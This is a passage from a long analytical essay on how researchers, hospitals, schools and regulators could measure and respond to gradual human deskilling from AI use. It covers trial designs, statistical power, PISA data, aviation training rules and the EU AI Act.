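Random assignment doesn't separate lost skill from lower effort, because either can lower scores once the AI is taken away. Liu and colleagues found that some people skipped more questions after losing access, so their scores reflect both skill and effort. Paying a random half of the participants for correct answers could help separate the two. If the gap between the AI and control groups disappears among those who are paid, the AI group still had the skill. A second test a week later would show whether people recover once they are used to working alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a trial by Contractor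 and Reyes that included such a test. In that trial of 211 people, access to an assistant raised unassisted scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week.

The main practical problem is getting people to stick to their assigned groups. Few people will avoid AI for five years because a researcher asked them to. If a fifth of each group does the opposite of what the researchers asked, the difference between the groups shrinks by 40%, and the trial needs nearly three times as many people to detect it.

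Organisations can help separate AI's effect on staff skill from other changes by introducing AI at different sites at different times, in random order, and regularly testing how staff at every site perform without it. Gan and Gan (2026) propose a trial of this kind in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Suppose the detection rate without AI falls from 28% to 24% at hospitals that have the system, and from 28% to 26% at hospitals still waiting for it. At the hospitals with the system, the AI probably caused two points of the drop, and something else, perhaps a change in the patients, caused the other two. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't make this comparison in their Polish colonoscopy study because it had no hospitals still waiting for AI.

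The comparison gets much weaker once the last site receives its system, because researchers can then only compare longer use with shorter use. They can therefore learn little from a one-year rollout about a loss that takes five years, and few hospitals would wait five years for a system they believe saves lives.

Even if everyone already has AI, an employer can test the same people without it every year. This works best for deskilling, the loss of skills people once had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible way for AI use to go wrong, because earlier assessments had shown that the person was competent. Trainees have no such record to compare against. Repeated tests can also hide a loss, since people improve at a test by retaking it, and those who expect to do badly may stop taking it.

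Researchers can look for never-skilling on a large scale by comparing this year's newly qualified doctors with those who qualified in 2019, using the same test at the same career stage. But a difference in scores might not be due to AI, because the pandemic disrupted some doctors' training, and medical schools change their courses and whom they admit. The comparison is also possible only if somebody kept the 2019 results.

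### How many cases it takes

A good design still needs enough cases. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a change when there is none, and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. On those terms, the number of cases needed in each period is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates before and after. To detect a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital needs about 800 cases in each period. To detect a fall from 28% to 27%, it needs about 31,000, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

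A gradual decline can take years to detect. Suppose a hospital does 800 colonoscopies a year without AI, and its detection rate falls by one percentage point a year. After the first year, it has about a 7% chance of finding a statistically significant change, compared with 5% if the rate had stayed the same. If it keeps comparing the latest year with the first, it has to wait six years for an 80% chance. By then, the decline will have caused its doctors to miss growths in about 170 patients. Fitting a trend line through every year's results shortens the wait to about five years.

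Hospitals could pool their results instead. Together, about 40 hospitals of this size could detect a one-point fall within a year, if their doctors were declining at similar rates. Small studies are a problem in education too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a review of 56 studies of learning with AI, only 21% of which were large enough to meet minimum requirements for statistical power.

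A better test also reduces the number of cases needed. Suppose 40% of patients have a growth and doctors find one in 70% of those patients, which gives the overall rate of 28%. Examining the other 60% doesn't measure how well the doctors spot growths. If the doctors instead watch recorded examinations that all contain a growth, a fall from 28% to 22% in the clinic corresponds to a fall from 70% to 55% on the recordings. Detecting that fall takes about 160 viewings in each period instead of 800 patients. Detecting the one-point fall takes about 5,400 viewings instead of 31,000 patients, or 270 viewings for each of 20 doctors. The calculation treats every viewing as independent, so these figures are too low if some doctors are declining much faster than others.

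Testing doctors on recordings is also safer than turning off AI during real colonoscopies. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points, as the trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues suggest, 800 colonoscopies without it would miss growths in about 64 more patients. But recordings can't show whether a doctor moves the camera carefully at the end of a long day. Hospitals that already have days without AI, such as during maintenance, should record those results too. If doctors do as well as before on recordings but worse on those days, they can probably still recognise growths but are looking less carefully or handling the camera less skilfully.

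### What the existing data can show

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence that people get worse at working without AI as one contested observational study of colonoscopy, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. Studies that follow people over time are especially rare.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) is one attempt to measure gradual loss. It reports three surveys of students and staff at a German institute of technology over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included the same four mathematics problems, and participants got 75.0%, then 76.1%, then 72.3% of the answers right. The share of people who thought they could solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90% to 72.7%.

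This apparent trend is very weak evidence of lost skill. Participants could use ChatGPT on the problems, and by the third survey nearly two-thirds did so on the hardest one, so the scores partly measure how well people did with its help. People joined and left between surveys, and there was no comparison group. Confidence fell from 18 of 20 people to 16 of 22, which could easily be chance, and people who feel less able may not have lost any skill.

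Even the overall scores are misleading, because not everyone answered every problem. In the second survey, 31 people answered the easiest problem and only 15 answered the hardest. If each problem counts equally, the small rise from 75.0% becomes a fall to 71.9%. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about the hardest problem in the third survey, with 47.8% correct in one place and 13.0% in another. Hümmer and colleagues call their results exploratory and accept that the results can't support causal claims, but elsewhere they say they have documented skill erosion.

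Large public surveys have many participants, but it is hard to identify causes from them. The best known is PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. In *International launch of PISA 2025*, Mathias Cormann (2026) compares it to an opinion poll because it tests a carefully chosen sample in each country. Pupils take it under supervision and without a chatbot, so it measures unassisted performance.

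Average mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by 22 points between 2015 and 2025, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Kurs' *Teenagers' reading skills fall to record low* puts the fall in reading at 28 points, which the OECD equates to about a year and a half of schooling. Science fell by only 7 points, according to the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*. By 2025, 46% of pupils in OECD countries were using chatbots at least once a week to help them learn, but these figures alone can't establish whether chatbot use contributed to the declines.

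But much of the decline came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Ara's *Free fall in PISA tests* reports that the OECD average fell by 10 points in mathematics and 14 in reading, apparently since the previous round in 2022. If so, about half of the decade's fall in each subject happened before ChatGPT was released. In some countries, results have been stagnating or falling for well over a decade. Schools also closed during the pandemic, and Kurs reports that the OECD links the trend to several things, including screen time, digital distractions and AI.

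Some of the fall may also be due to lower effort, since pupils who rush through a text may be able to read it well. The share of pupils who read quickly but inaccurately, which the OECD calls "hasty reading", nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%.

PISA also tests different pupils each time, so it can't show whether any individual pupil got worse. Comparing pupils who use chatbots with those who don't wouldn't solve this, because struggling pupils may ask for more help and keen ones may ask more questions. Governments will also have to wait for new results. PISA has moved to a four-year cycle, K-12 Dive reports, and the next round is in 2029.

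The 2025 round tested computational problem solving, in which pupils use digital tools, alongside the usual subjects. The OECD (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of pupils reached the relevant level, but only half of all pupils did so while also showing basic proficiency in reading, mathematics and science. Roughly one pupil in seven therefore reached that level with the tools but lacked basic proficiency in at least one of those subjects. This approach is promising because a survey could use it to compare performance with and without AI, although the 2025 results don't measure AI's effects on pupils.

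The latest round of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, mostly in 2022 and 2023. Over the previous decade, literacy had clearly improved only in Denmark and Finland, and had stagnated or fallen elsewhere. Few participants could have used a chatbot for more than a few months, so AI can hardly explain the results. Ageing populations and migration may partly explain them.

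The adult survey is more valuable as a baseline. Because it covers many ages, researchers can compare people born in 1985 with others born that year who take the test later. They can also compare people of the same age in different years, which helps to separate ageing from other changes. But the survey comes only about once a decade, and it tests general literacy and numeracy, so it could miss the loss of a specialised skill, such as programmers' ability to debug.

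### What usage logs leave out

AI companies have far more data than any survey does. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an Anthropic report on 574,740 conversations with students. In about 47% of them, the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. This is good evidence that students rely on AI, but it doesn't show what they can do without it.

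A chatbot's logs don't show whether a student who asks for a complete solution copies it or studies it line by line that evening. If she stops asking for solutions, the logs also don't show whether she learned the method or switched to another company's chatbot.

Logs are much more useful when paired with unassisted tests. The large analysis of tutoring software could detect a decline because it included supervised tests. Scores on unsupervised work rose over the same period, so a teacher who saw only that work would have thought pupils were improving. *When the Scaffold Stays On* similarly compares years of programming practice with results in contests that ban AI, because practice records can hide a person's skill level.

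*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* proposes doing this for general chatbots, by linking the logs of consenting users with independent tests. The logs would accurately record how much people use AI and for what, which surveys measure badly. But heavy and light users differ in other ways, so researchers would still need to randomise something, such as whether the chatbot gives hints or answers.

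### Substitutes for a test of judgment or meaning

The hospital can score its doctors' answers because it knows where the growths are. Researchers have no agreed test of judgment or meaning, but they can measure parts of them.

Hümmer and colleagues suggest giving people AI solutions that contain deliberate mistakes and seeing whether they notice. This measures how well people scrutinise an AI's output. The marker also has to count how often people reject correct output, since someone who rejects everything will catch every mistake. In a numerical example by Gan and Gan, reviewers who wrongly flag 5% of sound work catch 21.5% of errors. If they are willing to flag 20% of sound work, they catch 50.6% without being any more skilled. A standard measure of the underlying ability is

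*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound work flagged),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It comes to about 0.86 in both cases.

Another possibility is to score people's predictions, which can be checked against what happens. A manager might say there is an 80% chance that a new employee will still be there in a year. The Brier score, where lower is better, squares the difference between her forecast and the outcome, so she scores 0.04 if he stays and 0.64 if he leaves. Her average over a hundred forecasts made without AI would give some idea of her judgment of people. This method can't measure whether she treats them fairly, because no later event will settle that.

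Researchers could study how people reach moral decisions. They could ask someone to write about a quarrel without using AI, then have readers who don't know whether she uses a chatbot count how often she considers the other person's point of view. They could also give her the same case twice, months apart and with only the names changed, to see whether she decides it the same way. Neither test shows that her decision is right, since a person can consider every side and still choose badly, or be consistently unfair.

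Loss of meaning is harder to measure, because people's answers can adapt to the loss. Anchoring vignettes offer a partial solution. In a 2004 paper, Gary King and colleagues asked people to rate their own situation and those of several fictional characters on the same scale. People in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the same characters.

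Each year, a council could ask an officer to rate how meaningful her own job is, and also the job of a fictional officer who only checks AI reports. If she rates her own job 7 every year but her rating of the fictional job rises from 3 to 6, her standards have probably changed. This comparison could show that she has adapted, but not whether her old standard was right.

### When people train for the test

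Any of these measures can become less informative once people have a reason to do well on them. Brian Jacob (2005) studied Chicago's schools after the city attached consequences to a test. Scores on that test rose sharply, but younger pupils made no comparable gains on a state test that carried no such consequences.

The usual detection rate for colonoscopy has a similar problem. It counts patients in whom the doctor finds at least one growth, so finding a second in the same patient doesn't raise the doctor's rate. Counting every growth would remove the incentive to stop looking after the first, though it might encourage doctors to spend time on tiny, harmless ones.

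Practising for an unassisted test can be useful. If doctors spend February examining recordings without AI because they have a test in March, they are keeping up a skill the hospital wants them to keep. Practice becomes a problem when the test is much narrower than the job. Pupils whose writing is measured with one timed essay may just memorise an essay, and reviewers tested on planted mistakes may learn what those look like without getting better at finding real ones.

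Test-setters can make it harder for people to learn the test by drawing new questions from a large pool. They can also keep a second test that has no consequences for anyone. If scores rise on the first test but not on the second, people have probably learned the first test. Employers face a trade-off, though, because people may not try on a test that has no consequences, so low scores may reflect low effort rather than lost skill.

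### What a hospital or school could start now

Neither needs to wait for a perfect study. A reasonable minimum would be:

| | Hospital | School |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted test, twice a year | 60 recorded cases per doctor, 50 of them with a growth | A supervised test of skills that pupils practise at home, with some questions from before 2022 |
| Record of AI use | The share of each doctor's cases in which the AI was on | Which assignments allowed AI, and how pupils used it |
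| Test of scrutiny | A few AI results with planted mistakes, on recordings only | A few AI answers with planted mistakes |
| Beginners | Trainees' scores, kept separately by year of entry | Each year group's scores at the same age |
| Sense of purpose | Ratings of satisfaction, meaning and a fictional job | Ratings of interest and of pride in their own work |

The list leaves out hours of training because, as Gan and Gan point out, counting them doesn't show what people have learned. The UN panel similarly complains that standard measures of capacity count inputs such as training programmes.

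A hospital testing 20 doctors on the recorded cases could reliably detect a fall of about six percentage points in the share of growths they find, such as from 70% to 64%. That is not precise enough to detect a small decline in one year, but 40 hospitals using the same recordings could together detect a fall of about one point. A school could also share questions with its neighbours. Old examination papers sometimes survive with the marks for each question, so the school may have a baseline from before ChatGPT, which the hospital may lack.

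The best time to start measuring is before AI is introduced. A hospital that is about to buy a system can test all its doctors first, then introduce the system one department at a time, in random order. A hospital that has used AI for three years can't go back and measure how its doctors performed before, but if they are still getting worse, a test this month and another next year may show the decline. If the decline has already levelled off, the two results will look the same, and the hospital will have to compare its doctors with similar ones elsewhere who have never used AI, which will become harder as fewer such doctors remain.

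## Which rules and practices could catch gradual loss in time?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody knows enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

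Oil companies, for example, began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly, and car makers then designed engines that needed it. Most rich countries began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

A hospital can easily stop using an AI system in the first month. Five years later, the hospital may have shortened its appointments, let some senior doctors go, and trained new doctors who have never worked without the system. Switching the system off would then lengthen the waiting list, even if everyone agreed that the doctors had lost skill.

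Collingridge proposed keeping decisions easy to correct instead of relying on prediction. For slow harms, that means measuring people's abilities from the start and making sure they can still work without the AI while the results come in.

### What a monitoring rule needs

To catch gradual loss, a rule needs a baseline, a threshold for unacceptable decline, someone required to check for it, and a response agreed in advance. If any of these is missing, the rule is likely to fail. A hospital with a baseline but no threshold can dismiss every decline as a blip. Without an agreed response, a manager who gets bad results in a busy winter has a strong incentive to order another study rather than act.

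A lower threshold for action catches more real declines but raises more false alarms. Suppose a hospital tests 20 doctors on 50 recorded growths each, and they find 70% of them at baseline. If the hospital acts whenever the result falls by three percentage points or more, it will catch a true six-point fall about 92% of the time, but it will raise a false alarm in about 7% of tests when nothing has changed. If it waits for a six-point fall, false alarms almost disappear, but it will miss a true six-point fall half the time.

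The response should therefore depend on the size of the fall. After a three-point fall, the hospital could have every doctor practice without AI for an hour a month, which does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false. It could save more disruptive steps, such as keeping trainees off the system for their first year, for a larger fall or a second bad result.

### How aviation does it

Airlines already have rules to keep pilots from losing skills to automation. These rules came mostly from crashes, not from measurements of gradual decline. In February 2009 a Colgan Air captain responded wrongly to a stall warning near Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. The Air France crash in the Atlantic followed in June. French investigators recommended regular compulsory exercises in manual flying, and the US Congress ordered better training on stalls.

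In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The European regulator gave similar advice that year. An FAA rule issued in November 2013 requires airline pilots to use a simulator to practise stalls, flying by hand at low speed, and flying without reliable speed readings. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply, ten years after the crashes.

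Regulators also require regular checks. A captain at a US airline generally has to pass a proficiency check every year, with another check or simulator training in between. Pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Pilots who fail a check can't carry passengers until they have retrained and passed, however busy the airline is.

Even so, these rules are better at catching incompetence than gradual decline, because a pilot who goes from excellent to barely adequate still passes. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Counting landings is also a poor measure of skill at the mental tasks that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble.

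This system would be hard to copy in most occupations. Regulators can ground pilots because pilots need a licence, but nobody has that power over programmers or translators. Airlines also agree on which emergencies a pilot must handle, and simulators can reproduce them safely. There is no comparable simulator for deciding whether to fire an employee. A pilot's basic task also changes slowly, whereas programming changes enough that a programmer may be right to let some old skills go.

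The model fits best where people hold licences, know what a good result looks like, and may have to take over quickly. Doctors who read scans are a fairly good match, and so are people who run electricity grids. In North America, grid staff already need certification and often practise emergencies on simulators.

### What current AI rules require

None of the main AI laws now in force or adopted clearly requires anyone to measure whether users lose skill over time:

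| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement | Must anyone measure change in users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | People must be able to oversee high-risk AI | No |
| EU, AI literacy | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 | Employers must support staff's understanding of AI | No |
| China, human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 | Checks on mental health risks, time limits, reminders | Perhaps for dependence, but not for skill |
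| California, companion chatbots | January 2026 | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, suicide protocols, break reminders for minors | No |

The EU AI Act comes closest to naming the problem. *Article 14*, which the European Commission has published online, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system, stop it, and "remain aware" of the risk of automation bias.

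Being aware of a bias is different from resisting it, and neither is the same as keeping a skill. A company that sells a colonoscopy system could put a warning about overreliance in the manual and on the screen, and a doctor could read it every morning and still get worse at finding growths. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to make users aware of the bias will be hard to enforce, and that it focuses on the companies that make AI while neglecting causes in the design and the workplace. For example, giving doctors ten minutes per patient may encourage overreliance more than anything on the screen does.

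The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. A regulator could interpret this to mean that these people must stay competent, which would give hospitals a reason to test them, though the Act doesn't mention such tests.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and exam marking, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So the hospitals that have used AI longest may be among the last to face the rules. An ordinary chatbot that a pupil uses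 for homework probably doesn't count as high-risk.

The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Employers previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, and the law explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* still advises firms to keep records of these measures. Even the earlier duty wouldn't have protected skills, because someone can know a lot about how AI fails and still be unable to do the job without it.

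A more promising part of the Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after release. *Article 72*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the original text, requires them to collect data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that monitoring should, where relevant, cover how a system interacts with other AI systems. Neither mentions changes in the people who use a system, so good results with it could hide their loss of skill. A regulator could still argue that a system doesn't allow effective oversight if its overseers can no longer spot its mistakes, but nobody has tested that argument.

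Chalkidis and Søgaard know of no AI law that directly addresses deskilling or addiction, apart from China's measures on AI services that imitate people. They say these measures include checks on mental health risks, limits on usage time, and reminders that the user is talking to a machine, but that the exact scope is unclear. A draft from December 2025 would have required companies to assess how dependent users had become. Such an assessment could detect change if companies repeated it for the same person. But it would cover only emotional dependence, so it would not detect that a pupil had forgotten how to do fractions.

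The rules have had some effect. The *South China Morning Post* reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the rules' start date approached. Removing a product prevents it from doing further harm, but also ends any chance of learning how it affected its users.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports could show a rise in emergencies, but they can't show gradual withdrawal, such as a lonely man no longer answering his friends' invitations.

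### Treating AI exposure like pollution

Each of these laws covers one system or one kind of service. A 13-year-old may get help with homework from one chatbot, talk about her friends with another, and watch videos that an algorithm picks. Each might have a small effect on her, and no regulator would assess the combined effect.

Šucha (2026), in *The silent accumulation*, proposes borrowing from environmental health, where scientists learned that pollutants at individually acceptable levels can do harm in combination. He describes a person's exposure to AI along five dimensions:

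- how often they use it
- how long they use it, both at a time and over their lifetime
- how strongly it shapes their thinking, for example through personalisation
- how many different systems they use
- how old they are when they use it

He also distinguishes three ways in which effects could combine. If the homework chatbot alone lowers the girl's test score by two points and the video feed alone lowers it by three, additive effects would lower it by five. If each makes the other worse, the loss might be nine. A third possibility is that her score may not fall until her total exposure passes some threshold. Researchers could tell these apart by comparing people who use neither, one, or both.

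Šucha wants to track attention, control of emotions, social connection, independent decision-making and sense of identity, mostly by adding questions and tasks to existing surveys such as PISA. That would be fairly cheap, and the results would belong to the public rather than AI companies. But like the OECD's adult survey, such general tests could miss the loss of a particular skill.

His plan starts with three years of baseline monitoring in groups with different exposure to AI. He accepts that the case for strict rules gets weaker if exposure doesn't predict any difference beyond what demographic factors explain, and it's good that he says so in advance. Even if exposure did predict a difference, that alone wouldn't show that AI caused it. He would also start testing assessments with developers in the second year, before the first results were complete.

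His other proposals are less convincing. He suggests simulating artificial populations to predict effects decades ahead, but nobody has measured most of the effects the simulation would need as inputs. He also estimates that attention, social connection and similar capacities are worth several per cent of global GDP, but doesn't show how he reached that figure.

As Šucha acknowledges, the comparison with pollution has limits because people use AI deliberately. They also benefit from it. Lead has no known safe level in a child's blood and no benefit, whereas an hour with a good AI tutor can teach a child more than an hour without one. A limit on total exposure to AI would count that hour the same as an hour of harmful use.

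### Monitoring after release, as with medicines

Medicines are a closer comparison to AI because people use both for their benefits. Regulators approve medicines after trials that may be too short to reveal slow harms, and then keep monitoring the medicines in use.

The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, after a trial of about 2,600 people found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among those taking it. The difference appeared only after 18 months of use. Doctors could already report suspected side effects, but such reports work best for rare and strange reactions, and few doctors suspect a painkiller when a 65-year-old has a heart attack.

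People forget things and miss growths without AI too, so a lost skill is hard to trace to AI, just as a heart attack is harder to trace to a drug than a strange reaction is. A website where users report deskilling would therefore achieve little. It would be better to copy the medical regulator's power to make a company run a study after approval. For example, the maker of an AI colonoscopy system might have to compare hospitals that have it with hospitals still waiting for it, and publish the results whatever they were.

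A medicine stays the same for decades, though, while an AI company would probably replace a chatbot before a long study of it ended. Studies could instead focus on features that outlast a model, such as whether a chatbot gives a pupil the answer straight away.

Companies could also monitor reliance themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. So a company can estimate at least one kind of reliance, but a percentage for one week doesn't show whether the same people are becoming more attached.

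A more useful measure would follow consenting users over time. If a student showed her own attempt in 40% of her maths questions last year and 10% this year, she is probably handing more of the work to the AI. This still wouldn't show what she can do alone. Companies would prefer measures that make them look good, so a regulator would need to choose one measure for all of them. Somebody would also have to keep records of what individual students asked, which would reduce their privacy.

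### Changing the tool or the timetable

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that chatbots should sometimes make users think before giving them an answer. They instructed the model DeepSeek V3.2 to protect users' thinking by asking questions. When asked to suggest a recipe, the model normally gave a long answer straight away, but with the instruction it first asked about the request. Questions about what is in the fridge may lead to a better recipe without improving the user's thinking. Chalkidis and Søgaard tried this on only three toy examples and say that the effects still need testing.

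The evidence is better for making people commit to an answer first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more. The study measured mistakes during the task, so it doesn't show that anyone kept more skill.

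For learning, the best evidence is still the Turkish tutor, which prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot caused. Using AI in a way that protects learning may take only slightly longer. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who asked only about concepts took two or three minutes longer than those who had AI write everything, though they chose their own approach. Since July 2025, ChatGPT has had a study mode that guides students step by step. Students in a hurry can switch it off, so schools probably have to decide when pupils use it.

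Chalkidis and Søgaard also propose that chatbots suggest breaks or stop responding after a fixed time. They expect people with an addiction to ignore suggestions, and note that free plans already cut users off for financial reasons. Time limits make some sense for companion chatbots but are a poor way to prevent deskilling. A programmer can hand over a whole day's work in 20 minutes, and a student who argues with a chatbot for three hours may be learning a lot.

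The alternative is to leave the tool unchanged and schedule practice without it. A trial by Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) varied how often hospital staff practised resuscitation on a dummy. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months and 15% of those who practised once a year. Resuscitation is a short physical routine, so diagnosis or debugging may need a different schedule. But the trial suggests that practising once a year is too little for some skills.

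Practice reduces output at first, and whether later gains make up for the loss depends on how much people still have to learn. In the earlier worked example, a computer technician's skill fell when AI handled 80% of the faults. If her employer cut the AI's share to 50%, she and the AI would at first fix about 88% of faults together instead of 92%. After about 28 weeks they would be fixing more than under the old arrangement, and after about 75 weeks the extra fixes would have made up for the early shortfall.

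That result depends on practice continuing to improve her skill. If she could never get above the 80% she started with, the even split would settle at 81% of faults fixed, compared with 85% when the AI handled most of them. Her own skill would be much higher, at 67% instead of 44%, but the employer would give up some output every week to keep it there, as a kind of insurance. All these figures are made up.

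Practising on separate exercises, where they exist, is less disruptive than practising during real work. For example, an hour a month on recorded colonoscopies takes about 0.6% of a doctor's working time and doesn't require examining any patient without the AI.

### Paternalism, cost and acting too soon

Many people will object that adults can decide for themselves which skills to keep. This is a strong objection to a law that made everyone's chatbot withhold answers, but a much weaker one to testing doctors, whose patients share the risk. Children are a harder case. Chalkidis and Søgaard want enforced limits for the most vulnerable users, including teenagers who use AI heavily, but a limit strict enough to protect one teenager may cut off another who is using the chatbot well.

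Rules could also protect the wrong skills. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that the danger is handing work to AI without deciding what people should still do, rather than deskilling itself. A 1970s law protecting every existing skill would have kept calculating square roots by hand in the syllabus. Rules should therefore name the few abilities people need when the AI fails or makes mistakes, and leave the rest unprotected.

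The European Union weakened its AI literacy duty partly because of the burden on smaller firms, and regular tests would cost more than a training video. If each recorded case takes two minutes, a hospital that tests 20 doctors on 60 cases twice a year would need about 80 hours of their time annually. That is modest for a hospital, but a translation agency with six employees would have to invent its own test. It makes sense to start testing in jobs where mistakes can kill people and where many employers can share one test.

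Tests can also become a way to watch and punish staff. A doctor who expects to lose her job over a bad score will look for ways around the test or oppose it. Airlines face this problem with recordings of routine flights, and many analyse them without identifying the crew. A hospital could similarly give each doctor her own score and show managers only the average, though it would then need a separate way to deal with a doctor who had become dangerous.

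Finally, regulators may act before they know enough. The evidence for lasting loss is thin, and Orben's history of technology panics is a reason not to base strict rules on a few short experiments. Collingridge's dilemma isn't enough reason to act early, because rules become entrenched too. Trainers and auditors whose business depends on a compulsory test will defend it whether or not it helps anyone.

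A duty to measure is easier to reverse than a ban, and it produces the evidence that would justify either stricter rules or none. Lawmakers could set the duty to expire after five years unless the results showed a decline. They would need to ensure the studies were large enough, however, because reassuring results from a single hospital would be a poor reason to stop measuring.
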